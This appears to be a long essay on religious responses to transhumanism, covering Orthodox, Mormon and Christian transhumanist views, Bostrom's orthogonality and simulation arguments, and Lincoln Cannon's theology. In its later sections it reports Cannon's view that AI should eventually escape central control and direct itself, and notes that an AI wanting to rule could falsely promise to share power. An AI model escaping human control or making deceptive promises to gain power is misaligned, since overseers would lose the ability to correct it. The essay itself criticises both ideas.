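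Orthodox writers seem to disagree about how much people contribute to their own deification. Gallaher describes a "patient, arduous self-work" of prayer, repentance and discipline, while Bigorski Monastery's *Transhumanism and Deification* denies that deification is a reward for those who "strive tirelessly and follow strict instructions". The two accounts are compatible if people must prepare for deification through effort but can receive it only as a gift.

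Gallaher calls transhumanism "Satanic" and says he means this literally. He takes his two main terms from Russian religious thinkers: "Godmanhood", in which God becomes human so that people can share his life, and "Mangodhood", in which people try to make themselves gods. Gallaher connects Mangodhood with the serpent in Genesis, who told Eve that she and Adam would be like God if they ate the forbidden fruit.

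Several early theologians whom Gallaher cites did not think that the fruit Adam and Eve ate was bad. Ephrem the Syrian, a fourth-century poet, compared it to fruit that is sweet in season and bitter to anyone who picks it too soon. On this view, God would have given Adam and Eve both knowledge and immortality if they had waited. Gallaher therefore accuses transhumanists of "seizing our divine inheritance before we are ready for its responsibility", not of wanting things that people were never meant to have.

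Readers who do not believe in the devil can set aside the literal charge and still take the charge about readiness seriously. Driving is not wrong, but a ten-year-old is not ready to do it. However, Gallaher takes readiness to mean loving obedience to God, which a secular regulator could not test for. Some of his evidence about what transhumanists want is also second-hand, because he relies heavily on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes a project to turn humans into gods but is not a spokesman for the movement.

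*Perpetual progress* is another idea that sounds the same in transhumanism and Christianity. It was one of Max More's principles for the Extropians, and it is also the usual name for a teaching of Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. According to *The Pilgrim’s Progress or Regress?* (2024), Gregory reasoned that God is infinite, so nobody can finish becoming like him, and human perfection therefore consists in always growing. Ronald Cole-Turner, a Protestant theologian, infers from Gregory that Christians cannot name a fixed goal for human enhancement. *The Pilgrim’s Progress or Regress?* answers that Gregory meant growth in the love of God, whereas transhumanists want power and self-fulfilment.

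Gregory does seem to mean something moral and spiritual, so it is hard to cite him in support of brain implants. But the description of transhumanists is too sweeping. A woman who works on life extension because her mother has dementia is not obviously motivated by self-love.

### More capable people are not better people

Christians have another reason to doubt that enhancement could save anyone. They believe that people often do wrong because their wills are disordered, not because they lack knowledge or strength. St Paul complained that he did the very things he hated. The commission writes of a "wounded freedom" and traces it to the story in Genesis, in which people who break with God are then at odds with themselves, one another and the rest of creation, divisions that a better memory would not heal.

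The argument has three steps:

1. People often do serious wrong even though they have the knowledge and ability to do right.
2. Enhancement gives them more knowledge and ability.
3. So enhancement will not stop this kind of wrongdoing, but it will enable people to do more damage.

A reader can accept the first step without believing in original sin. In *The Pilgrim’s Progress or Regress?*, a physician describes how their sister Lillian died after treatment for leukaemia. The bone marrow transplant had removed every detectable cancer cell, but a liver biopsy seemed to set off the complications that killed her. The family asked to speak to the doctor who had performed the biopsy. He needed no more intelligence to talk to them, but a nurse told them he would not see them because he dealt only with the liver and not with the lungs.

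Greater ability may sometimes make people behave better. People who score higher on intelligence tests have fewer convictions for violent crime on average, and a cleverer person may be quicker to foresee who will get hurt. But the harm could still increase if people's power grew faster than their behaviour improved. If enhancement halved the chance that someone would attempt an atrocity but let each attempt reach ten times as many victims, the expected harm would be five times as great.

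Transhumanists could also try to make people more virtuous. Gallaher mentions a proposal by the philosopher Mark Walker to do this with biotechnology. If it worked, there would be fewer murders, which theologians should welcome. They would still not call it salvation, because it would not reconcile anyone with God or make up for past wrongs. The more important problem for now is that, as Benson-Tilsen admits, nobody knows how to select even for wisdom or sanity, so enhancement would mostly offer more capability.

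### Sin and misaligned AI

AI safety researchers make a similar claim about machines. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This contradicts the assumption MIRI's founders began with, that greater intelligence entails greater morality.

Theologians thought about great power and intelligence without goodness long before AI existed. Christians traditionally regard the devil as an angel with a superior mind and an evil will. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan describes how medieval Muslim and Christian thinkers, including the English Franciscan William of Ockham, asked what God could do through power alone, without regard to virtue. He compares the God of these thought experiments to a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

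A paperclip maximiser does not sin, however. A sinner turns away from a good that God made people to desire. The machine pursues the goal it has and has not turned away from a better one, although its makers may have wanted something else. Engineers would therefore have to change its goal or stop it, whereas a sinner needs forgiveness and a change of heart.

Many theologians would also deny that intelligence and goodness are completely independent. Aquinas taught that anyone who saw God directly could not help loving him, so the highest knowledge brings right desires. Bostrom's thesis has no such exception. This disagreement should not reassure anyone about AI, because Aquinas also thought that no creature could reach this vision by its own natural powers.

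Belief in sin gives reason to doubt the safety researchers' own plans. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to rely on enhanced humans, who would share our basic motives. A theologian could accept this and still doubt that those motives would be good. Similarly, an AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would be aligned in one common sense of the word, but it would give a cruel owner far more power to be cruel.

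### Did transhumanists inherit their hopes?

Some of the evidence that transhumanism descends from Christianity is quite strong. Transhumanists often name Francis Bacon, who hoped to regain Eden through science, as a forerunner. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted humanity to raise all the dead through its own efforts, a task he called the essence of Christianity. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard de Chardin's best-known book, although he could not accept Teilhard's supernatural beliefs.

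The evidence from language is weaker. Cole-Turner traces the idea of transhumanism to Dante, who invented the verb *trasumanar* ("to pass beyond the human") to describe what happens to a soul on its way to glory. But Huxley could have combined "trans" and "humanism" without thinking of Dante.

Many of transhumanism's resemblances to Christianity may have other origins. People in most societies have feared death and wished to escape it, and the hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, written long before Christianity, looks for a way to avoid dying. Scholars who study old manuscripts reason that if two copies share the same odd mistake, one was probably copied from the other or both used the same source. Agreement where the text makes sense shows little about how the copies are related. Similarly, the wish to live longer is too common to show that transhumanism descends from Christianity. The belief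 that history is heading towards one final transformation is more unusual, so it is better evidence that Singularitarians such as Kurzweil owe something to Christianity.

German philosophers had a similar dispute about progress. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was a secular form of the Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress through their own discoveries and inventions, after the end of the world repeatedly failed to arrive. In his view, they inherited from Christianity only the question of where history as a whole is going, and then stretched the idea of progress to answer it.

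Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and sees the same habit in some hopes for AI, such as the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would permanently settle every important question. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has some interest in defending the subject. But he admits that he may have overstretched ideas in this way in his own book on human extinction.

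### What a likeness to religion proves

Even if transhumanism were proven to descend from religious ideas, that would not show that transhumanists are mistaken. Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists accepted the theory despite this resemblance.

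Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, nevertheless infers a lot from the similarities between prophecies of the end and predictions about AI. He finds six stages in the prophecies: a corrupt world, a warning, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a perfect age. He matches each stage to predictions about AI, with alignment researchers as the rescuers, and concludes that the warnings matter less as a concern for policymakers than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

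But Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck one and changed its orbit. If the pattern fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones, policymakers cannot use it to tell which kind they are facing. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. That is a good reason to ask for evidence from anyone who makes a new prediction. But no list could include a prediction of human extinction that had come true, because nobody would be left to write it.

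The stages do not fit AI warnings very well either. Thelot says the cataclysm in both stories is inevitable and necessary for paradise, but people who campaign to stop superintelligence from being developed think the cataclysm is avoidable and would lead to nothing good. Moynihan makes a related distinction between an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, and extinction, which leaves nobody in the universe who cares about morality.

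The same accusation is easy to make against almost any committed movement. Moynihan notes that opponents of climate science call its researchers fanatics, and that conservatives describe "woke" politics as a religion. The forum post *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)* says the real question is whether the Singularity hypothesis is plausible and what would follow from it. Transhumanists can also reverse the comparison. IEET's *Transhumanism and Religion*, from a think tank sympathetic to the movement, calls religion "premature transhumanism", an early attempt to overcome death by people who had no better means. Neither this comparison nor Thelot's six stages is an argument against Christianity or transhumanism.

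A secular critic may find transhumanism suspect because it resembles Christianity, but a Christian can hardly count that resemblance against it. Christians can argue instead that transhumanism is a counterfeit, but then they have to show where it differs from Christianity.

Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of religion and law, makes a legal version of the charge. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, he applies a test for religion that an American judge set out in 1979, based on whether a belief system addresses ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. May thinks that effective altruists and rationalists (a community that formed largely around Yudkowsky's writings) might meet it. He cites their interest in whether the world is a simulation and their pledges to give away a tenth of their income, like a tithe. He concedes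 that outward signs are the hardest requirement for them to meet.

American courts developed such tests to decide whom the constitution's religion clauses cover, not to judge whose beliefs are true. The Supreme Court has even treated atheists as religious for the purpose of refusing military service. May's more useful point is that laws should rest on reasons citizens can share, and that the public should know when experts belong to the same close community. The first half of that point is a reason to examine the arguments about AI one by one, since someone can accept the orthogonality thesis without believing anything about simulations or tithes.

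### Transhumanists who want no salvation

Bostrom denies that transhumanism is a religion. He grants that it may serve a few of the same purposes, such as giving people a sense of direction. But he says transhumanists rely on reason and evidence instead of supernatural help, and have no fixed set of dogmas.

Some critics agree with him that the two are fundamentally different. A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, says that "binding discipline is at the root of Biblical religion" and that transhumanists are not offering the same thing under another name. Transhumanism has no equivalent of the Sabbath or confession, and it does not require anyone to forgive an enemy.

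Bostrom's denial fits some transhumanists better than others. Kurzweil expects human intelligence to spread through the universe until the universe becomes conscious, and according to Gallaher he regards that conscious universe as God. It seems fair to call this a rival to Christian hope. Many people who support the same research only want to avoid dementia or keep walking at 90. They are not asking anyone to save them from sin or give history a purpose, so accusing them of seeking salvation in the wrong place makes little sense. Critics can still warn that a modest wish for health may grow into something closer to worship, as the Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson does when she calls the movement's devotion to technology a form of idolatry. But that warning is about how much people trust technology, and it applies equally to a patient who expects too much from an ordinary hospital.

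Transhumanists also don't have to give up their religion. Hughes (2007), a sociologist who helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, points out that the association's declaration does not rule out religious or supernatural belief. A person can support life extension and brain implants and still expect salvation only from God.

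## How do Mormon transhumanists answer the critics?

The charge that transhumanists want to make themselves gods is most persuasive to people who believe that no creature could become what God is. But Latter-day Saints, often called Mormons, have traditionally believed that human beings can become gods, as their founder taught. A small group of them see transhumanism as a way of practising their religion.

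### A God with a body

Joseph Smith founded the Latter-day Saint movement in New York State in 1830. In April 1844, less than three months before a mob killed him, he gave his boldest account of human destiny in a sermon in memory of a man named King Follett. He taught that God had once lived as a man on a world like this one, and told his listeners that they had to learn to be gods themselves.

Latter-day Saint scripture also describes spirit as a kind of matter, and gives God a body as tangible as a human one. Lincoln Cannon, an American software engineer with a degree in philosophy, is the best-known Mormon transhumanist. In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, Cannon (2015) explains that God found himself among minds and matter that already existed and organised a world out of chaos, rather than making the universe from nothing. If God is a material being who advanced to his present state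 within existing laws, it is reasonable to ask whether people could follow him by learning how those laws work.

Orthodox theologians say a deified person remains human, just as iron glowing in a fire remains iron. In *Most Theologians Misunderstand Theosis*, Cannon (2024) rejects any permanent difference in being between humanity and its Creator. His disagreement with the International Theological Commission, which condemns self-deification, is therefore about what God is, and no discovery about technology could settle it.

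Cannon accepts that transhumanists are trying to play God, and compares them to children who play at being adults. A child who never tried would never grow up. This is a good answer if God is a parent who wants his children to become what he is. It is a weaker answer to Gallaher's complaint that people are seizing their inheritance before they are ready. Cannon calls for "exquisite caution", but he does not say how people would know they were ready.

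The belief that spirit is matter does not make uploading easier to defend. Cannon imagines people moving their minds into sturdier bodies and using records of the past to rebuild their dead ancestors, perhaps as a form of resurrection. But if a dead woman's spirit is a particular portion of matter, a model engineers built from records would not contain it. In a 2026 essay, Cannon denies that identity is "atomic" and says it "admits of more and less". On that view, a reconstruction could be partly the ancestor, which is less than Latter-day Saints have usually hoped for.

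Other Mormon transhumanists are more cautious about virtual worlds. In Wayfare, a Latter-day Saint magazine, one told a critic that a simulated life would be a curse unless it were as relational and consequential as embodied life is now.

### A small association outside the Church

Cannon co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and led it for ten years. He also helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, which has a wider membership. The Mormon group is independent of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and its views are not Church teaching.

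The association is also tiny. Patheos' *What is Mormon Transhumanism?* identifies Gregory Smith, a Canadian physician who reviewed Cannon's 2015 article, as a board member of the Interpreter Foundation, a Latter-day Saint scholarly organisation. Smith reports there that the association had 591 members when he wrote, and only 255 when scholars were already citing Cannon as evidence that the Church was the religious tradition most favourable to transhumanism. The Church had more than 15 million members. Smith calls the scholars' claim "somewhat extravagant", and he is right that a few hundred enthusiasts cannot show what millions of people think, although the enthusiasts could still be right about what the doctrine implies.

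Cannon (2024) says in *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church* that most Church members respond with "cautious interest" when they first hear of the idea, and that the movement has begun to grow quickly in Africa. But in 2025 *Meridian Magazine*, a publication for Church members, published an attack on transhumanism, which Cannon (2025) called a "fear-mongering distortion" in *Distorting Transhumanism at Meridian Magazine*.

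### Does Mormonism require transhumanism?

Cannon argues that nobody can be a Mormon without being a transhumanist, at least implicitly. He bases the argument on four premises and supports each with scripture.

| Premise | One of the passages Cannon cites |
|---|---|
| God commands people to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work | God will not save people unless they use the means he has already provided |
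| Science and technology are among those means | God commands Nephi to build a ship to save his family |
| God's work is for people to help each other attain godhood | God describes his work as making people immortal |
| A glorified, immortal body is essential to godhood | God has a body glorified like the sun |

He concludes that God commands people to use science and technology to help each other attain glorified, immortal bodies.

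Most Latter-day Saints would accept that God wants people to use technology for some of his work. The argument depends on the stronger claim that he ordained it for raising the dead or making bodies immortal, which they would probably dispute. A father who tells his children to help him in the garden with the garden tools has not told them to fell a dead oak with a rake, even if felling the oak is part of the work. Nephi's ship shows that God may tell people to build a ship when they need to cross an ocean, but Latter-day Saints believe that resurrection comes to everyone through Christ, without human technology.

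Cannon can reply that his Church already expects the living to help save the dead, since members are baptized on behalf of ancestors who died without baptism. He also writes of an "ordinance of resurrection", citing a journal entry about Brigham Young, Smith's successor. But an ordinance is a rite, and Latter-day Saints think a rite such as baptism works because the person performing it has authority from God, not because of the water's physical effects.

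The word "implicitly" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, Cannon (2026) defines transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities, and rejects the charge that transhumanists want to escape their dependence as creatures. By this definition, anyone who wears glasses and considers it ethical is at least close to being a transhumanist. Critics object to the search for immortality, but few object to glasses. Cannon defended the search for immortality against Pope Leo XIV in "Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death", a January 2026 essay on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Community Voices* page.

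### The New God Argument

Cannon's other main argument is meant for people who do not start from Mormon scripture. Cannon (2019), in *Evolution of the New God Argument*, says that he and Joseph West wrote the first version in 2008. He has revised it many times since. In *New God Argument Version 3.3* (2016), Cannon introduced the word "superhumanity" for what he had called "superintelligent posthumanity". With that word, the 2015 version runs as follows:

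1. Humanity will not go extinct before it evolves into superhumanity.
2. Either humanity will probably go extinct first, or superhumanity would probably not have more destructive capacity than humanity, or superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than we are.
3. Superhumanity would probably have more destructive capacity than humanity.
4. So superhumanity would probably be more compassionate than we are.
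5. Either humanity will probably go extinct first, or superhumanity would probably not create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history, or superhumanity probably created our world.
6. Superhumanity would probably create many such worlds.
7. So superhumanity probably created our world.

Cannon calls the first line the Faith Assumption, lines 2 to 4 the Compassion Argument and lines 5 to 7 the Creation Argument. Together they point to a compassionate creator, whom he thinks some religions could recognise as God. He does not claim to have proved that God exists. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) says that people who trust in civilisation's superhuman potential should also trust in "that which may qualify as God".

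The Creation Argument comes from Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. Bostrom reasoned that at least one of three things is very likely: almost no civilisations at our stage become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage and run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If every simulation contains as many people as the real history did, then:

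share of people who are simulated = *fN* / (*fN* + 1)

If only one civilisation in a hundred runs simulations, but each of these runs 1,000, then *fN* is 10 and about 91% of people are simulated. Bostrom did not say which of the three possibilities was true. Cannon rules out the first with his Faith Assumption and the second with line 6, which leaves the third, that our world was created. Anyone who doubts that a simulation could be conscious will not accept this conclusion.

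Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Poland, has analysed the argument in detail. According to Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, he accepts that it is logically valid but finds it circular to make superhumanity both our descendant and our creator. Cannon answers that people are routinely both descendants and ancestors, and that one superhumanity could exist before us and another after us. This removes the circularity, but it also makes our creators a different civilisation from our descendants, so the Compassion Argument has to hold for every civilisation that survives, not only ours.

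Wójtowicz also points out that "probably" must mean a probability above 50%, and Cannon agrees. But two claims can each be probable without being probable together. For example, if there is a 60% chance that superhumanity created our world, and a 60% chance that any such creator is compassionate, the chance that we have a compassionate creator is only 36%.

The two halves of the argument are also in tension, because a compassionate civilisation seems less likely than a callous one to emulate its own history, including the plagues and massacres. Cannon replies with the Mormon story of a council in heaven before the world began, where God chose a plan with real suffering over a safe one because only the risky plan would let his children become creators. In an interview for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023), he calls evil a "necessary risk" in a world whose inhabitants can experience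 good. That might justify making a world in which a plague could happen, but it less clearly justifies emulating a history in which the creators already know that one did.

### From power to compassion

If a reader grants that humanity will survive and gain more destructive capacity, line 2 reduces to the claim that superhumanity would probably be more compassionate, which is the conclusion. The deduction is valid, but the reasons to believe its conclusion have to be given before line 2.

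Cannon believes this because he thinks a civilisation with enormous destructive power would destroy itself unless its members cared more about one another than people do now. He cites records suggesting that violence has fallen as governments have grown more powerful, and warnings that machine intelligence may destroy us unless we make sure it is friendly.

However, people can avoid destroying each other without compassion. The United States and the Soviet Union survived the Cold War partly because each feared the other's missiles. Cannon partly allows for this when he says the friendliness might be "instrumental cooperation" rather than compassion that anyone feels. But a creator who cooperated only out of fear would have no reason to be kind to creatures who could not threaten it.

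Compassion may also extend only to members of one's own group. Humans cooperate in far larger numbers than chimpanzees, yet they kill tens of billions of chickens a year. If superhumans cared deeply for one another but felt about us as most people feel about chickens, they could still survive for a very long time.

A civilisation could also survive because one ruler had all the weapons. *New God Argument Version 3.2* (Cannon, 2015) dealt with this by describing the destructive capacity in the Compassion Argument as "decentralized". The change makes the premise more plausible, because rivals who can all destroy each other need some way to get along. It also means the argument no longer covers a world with a single dominant superintelligence, the outcome many AI safety researchers fear most.

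### One superintelligence or many

In *AI Apocalypse*, written soon after Yudkowsky called in TIME for a halt, Cannon generally agrees with him about the risk from AI. He even thinks Yudkowsky is probably right that humanity will eventually perish, unless a superintelligence that shares human values already exists. Belief in God therefore gives Cannon a reason to hope that people can survive AI. But the God of his theology chose a world with real losses, so even a benevolent creator might let this civilisation fail.

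Cannon rejects a moratorium because he expects secretive groups to keep developing AI as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He wants to spread power out instead. In his talk *The Second War in Heaven*, he retells the story of the council with AI systems in place of the spirits. Lucifer had offered to redeem everyone in return for God's honour, and in the retelling one AI makes a similar offer: "I can upgrade all, none will be lost, so give me your power." Other AIs promise to stay aligned with humanity and to share what they gain. Cannon wants people to choose these AIs, and to raise human and artificial intelligence together. He would hold back any AI that tried to put itself above the rest, as the gods withheld bodies from Lucifer's followers.

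The comparison fails because the gods in the story were wiser than the spirits they tested, whereas people would be testing machines that might be more intelligent than they are. A machine that wanted to rule could also promise to share.

On his website, Cannon says that decentralised superintelligence would "almost certainly cooperate, ensuring alignment with human values". He also opposes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with a "Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis", the view that intelligence and goals are not completely independent. But even if many superintelligences did cooperate, they might do so at our expense. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, for example, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part.

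Spreading power out also multiplies the chances of misuse. If 1,000 independent groups could each cause a global catastrophe, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the world would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one that year (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With one group the chance would be 99.9%, but if that group became a tyranny, nobody could stop it. Cannon's Compassion Argument implies that decentralised destructive power is fatal to a civilisation without enough compassion. His position therefore requires people to become much more compassionate before, or at least while, power spreads. He says that without such a change we will probably use that power to destroy each other.

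In March 2026 he returned to this problem in *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*. He writes that the central risk is machine intelligence that "diverges from human interests", and that the remedy is "intimate integration" of human and machine intelligence under a shared purpose. He thinks religion can supply that purpose, because people become like God as communities rather than individually. He calls enhancement without that community "a more sophisticated form of selfishness", and here he agrees with many of transhumanism's religious critics. But integration, like other plans to merge with AI, would not by itself keep people in control.

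Two of his later essays from 2026 concern who should govern. "As One of Us" considers the proposal that a superintelligence might rule fairly because it could empathise with practically everyone. On this account, tyrants favour a faction only because they cannot think about everyone at once. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *artificial intelligence* page, he thinks centralised power would remain a high risk even then.

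In "The Vanguardism Trap," Cannon turns to Yudkowsky's fellow rationalists. He quotes a friend who smelled a "stench of fascism" in their discussions. The friend argues that if clear thinking is a scarce skill that people can train and test, those who have it can turn that distinction into political authority. Cannon sees the same pattern in Plato, Lenin and current plans to govern AI.

This is a fair warning about any plan to let a few enhanced geniuses decide whether a superintelligence is safe to build, but it is a much weaker reply to the arguments about AI risk. Medical skill is also scarce, trainable and testable, and doctors have sometimes abused their authority, but that does not make their diagnoses wrong. Yudkowsky has called for governments to stop everyone, including rationalists, from building superintelligence. Cannon wants somebody to decide which AI systems are trustworthy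 enough to gain power, so he too needs to distinguish those who pass a test from those who fail it.

### An apostle on AI

The Church's leaders have been more reserved. Gerrit Gong is one of its apostles, who rank just below the president and his counsellors. In 2025 he gave a speech on AI and human dignity at a meeting of Religions for Peace in Istanbul. Cannon (2025), in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it may be the most important speech on the subject by any leader of the Church.

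Gong and Cannon agree about concentrated power. Gong warned that it threatens the common good, especially when a few people "think they know best for all society". He did not want a small group of developers to dictate AI's moral values. He also compared misplaced trust in AI to a modern Tower of Babel.

Gong and Cannon differ over what AI is. Gong called it a "tool for good" and said that its only principles are those its creators put into it. He also said, "Man can create AI, but AI cannot create God." Cannon thinks "tool" is generally the wrong word for anything that might acquire a moral compass. He describes AI systems as humanity's "spirit children", who may gain moral agency if people raise them well, and he writes that AI "should become God with us".

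Cannon infers from Gong's speech that AI should eventually escape the control of any central power and direct itself. Cannon presents this as a careful reading of Gong in the light of Mormon theology, but it goes well beyond the speech. Gong wanted more people to have a say in how AI behaves, and someone can want that and still want humans to stay in charge of AI.

Treating AI as a child also poses a safety problem. Parents can usually correct their children for years before the children are stronger than they are, and human children inherit many of their parents' feelings. AI developers may have neither advantage. Cannon warns that if people oppress AI as a slave, it will increasingly embody their cruelty. That may be a good reason to treat AI kindly, but kind treatment would not show whether it was safe to give up control of it.

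### Checketts and the God who became God

In 2026 the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters organised a debate on whether society should support AI that enhances humanity and even produces a posthuman species, a proposition he sets out in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*. Cannon argued in favour in "My Affirmation of Superhumanity", which challenges other theologians' accounts of human dignity by drawing on the doctrine that people can become gods. Peters had already given his main objection in the *Patheos* interview. He welcomes new technology, but thinks every advance can bring both life and death, and that only God's grace can free people from this ambiguity. Cannon regards technology as one of the means God's grace provides.

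Levi Checketts, who teaches religion and philosophy at Hong Kong Baptist University, has also criticised Cannon's theology. He has written about transhumanism as a Catholic influenced by Teilhard de Chardin, and he thinks theology and ethics must keep developing. Checketts (2023) agreed with a group of bioethicists that AI-controlled brain interfaces would probably force bioethics to rework its concepts. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Cannon replied to the criticism of his theology by objecting that Checketts had mischaracterised him, but said they shared some ground on superhumanity and the Logos.

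The Gospel of John calls Christ the "Logos", or Word, through whom God made everything. A Catholic who follows Teilhard and a Mormon transhumanist can both see Christ as the goal of humanity's growth. But Catholics believe that the Word was God before anything else existed, whereas Cannon's God found himself in a universe he had not made. Most Catholics would see such a being as one more inhabitant of the universe, however powerful and kind, and would still ask why the universe exists. Cannon replies that superhuman creators deserve trust and emulation because of their compassion, knowledge and creative power. Those are good reasons to trust someone, but many believers would say that worship requires more.

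Cannon expects many intelligences to treat one another well because each depends on the others. Poverty, which Checketts examines alongside AI in his 2024 book *Poor Technology*, is a hard test for this plan. If a machine took a garment worker's job and she could not afford any enhancement, the powerful would no longer depend on her for anything. She would have to hope that they were compassionate even though they did not need to be.

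## How do Christian transhumanists answer the critics?

Cannon answers critics by saying that God himself was once a man, but most Christians cannot give this answer. Christian transhumanists outside the Mormon tradition therefore look to two earlier thinkers, one Orthodox and one Catholic, for another reason to think people may set out to transform themselves.

### Fedorov and Teilhard

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, held that death was humanity's common enemy and that raising the dead was its common task, a debt children owe their parents. He disliked ordinary progress because each generation benefits from the suffering of earlier ones, who get nothing. He expected the living to bring back even a girl who died of plague in 1349. Jonathan Gunnell, an engineer, writes in his chapter on Christian transhumanism in ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025) that Fedorov also wanted to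 divert military resources to controlling the weather, to prevent crop failures.

The Christian Transhumanist Association says that Fedorov inspired the space race. The claim has some basis, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight, read in Fedorov's library as a teenager. But it is unclear how much he took from Fedorov's philosophy, and the governments that paid for the rockets mostly wanted missiles and prestige. Russian transhumanists often cite Fedorov, but there is much less evidence that he influenced the Californian Extropians.

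Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) thought evolution had a direction. Matter had produced life, life had produced thought, and human thought was now forming a single layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He believed the noosphere would finally converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. His main books appeared only after his death, because his Church superiors would not let him publish them. ISCAST quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who thinks Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity.

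The association also says that Teilhard inspired modern secular transhumanism through his friendship with Julian Huxley. This overstates Teilhard's influence, because Huxley was already writing about humanity's part in evolution in the 1920s and did not meet Teilhard until the 1940s. Teilhard's influence is clearer through Frank Tipler, who borrowed the name "Omega Point" for the computer he predicted would exist at the end of time. Several of the association's early members became Christian transhumanists after reading Tipler's 1994 book. But Tipler's Omega Point depends on what intelligent life does, whereas Teilhard's already exists and draws the world towards itself.

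### The association and its affirmation

One of those readers was Micah Redding, an American software developer and preacher's son. In July 2013 he put out a call for people interested in a Christian transhumanist association, and 24 others signed it, including Cannon. The state of Tennessee recognised the group in May 2014, with Redding as executive director and Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian minister, as chair. About 14 people joined in its first membership campaign. One of these founding members, the engineer David Winyard, has since criticised the wider movement. In *Transhumanism*, Winyard (2020) finds the movement's view of God, human existence and salvation markedly different from the Bible's.

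In March 2016 the Christian Transhumanist Association invited the public to sign its affirmation, which now has five clauses:

1. God's mission includes transforming and renewing creation, humanity included, and Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death.
2. Members seek growth in every part of their humanity (spiritual, physical, emotional and mental) and at every level from the individual to the world.
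3. Science and technology express a God-given impulse to explore, and grow naturally out of being made in God's image.
4. Jesus's commands to love God and one's neighbour guide the members.
5. The intentional use of technology, "coupled with following Christ", can help people grow into their identity as humans made in God's image.

Few Christians would object to the first four clauses, though some would hesitate to list death beside hunger and injustice as something to work against. The fifth is the most distinctive, because it gives technology a part in making people what God wants them to be. The notes to the podcast episode *Coffee with Micah Redding* use bolder wording, in which technology "will" make people "more human", instead of the "can" on the association's site.

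The affirmation leaves out most of what makes secular transhumanism controversial. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 asserts a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities. It also refers to growth beyond "our current biological limitations" and extends moral concern to any future artificial minds. The affirmation does not claim a right to use technology this way, since it treats technology as part of a calling. It does not mention biological limits, posthumans, uploading or artificial minds, or say that human nature is open to redesign.

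### Healing, co-creation and resurrection

Gunnell, the association's vice-president, first argues that Christians have always had a duty to advance medicine, because Jesus healed the sick and told his disciples to do the same. He then argues that medicine is heading toward the future described in Isaiah 65, where anyone who dies at a hundred counts as a mere child. Since people in this passage still work and die, he concludes that it describes a time before the resurrection, one that might be "within reach in coming decades or a century or two".

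The passage supports the view that a very long life is a blessing. It is weaker evidence that people should engineer one, because it begins with God announcing that he will create new heavens and a new earth. Gunnell could answer that God often works through people. But Jesus healed people who were ill, and his example does not obviously extend to a healthy woman who wants a better memory. Ronald Cole-Turner, who advises the Christian Transhumanist Association, addresses this gap in an episode of its *Christian Transhumanist Podcast*, arguing that we can't settle moral questions by distinguishing therapy from enhancement.

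The second argument comes from Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran theologian who called human beings "created co-creators". They depend on God for their existence and abilities, but God also made them free to create new things. Redding endorses the idea in AI and Faith's *An Interview with Micah Redding on Christian Transhumanism*. He reasons that Genesis introduces God as a creator and then describes humans as being in his image, so creating must be part of what the image means. As an example, he says humans are the only species that can deflect an asteroid.

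Benek explains co-creation by describing how he colours pictures with his four-year-old son. If the boy one day colours better than he does, he says, that will not reduce his authority or love as a father. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks God would be jealous of human achievements. However, the Hebrew Bible uses the Genesis verb for "create" only with God as its subject, so the comparison between God's creating and ours is looser than Redding suggests. Co-creation also doesn't tell people what to make. People who build a nerve gas factory use the same creative gifts as people who build a hospital, and distinguishing between them requires another principle, such as the affirmation's command to love one's neighbour.

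The third argument is that Christians already expect a transformed body. St Paul says the perishable body will be raised imperishable, so the body people have now cannot be the final human form. Cole-Turner therefore rejects any theology that treats human nature "as fixed and final". This answers critics who think any great change to the body would betray humanity. It does not show that people may make the change themselves, because Paul expected God to make it.

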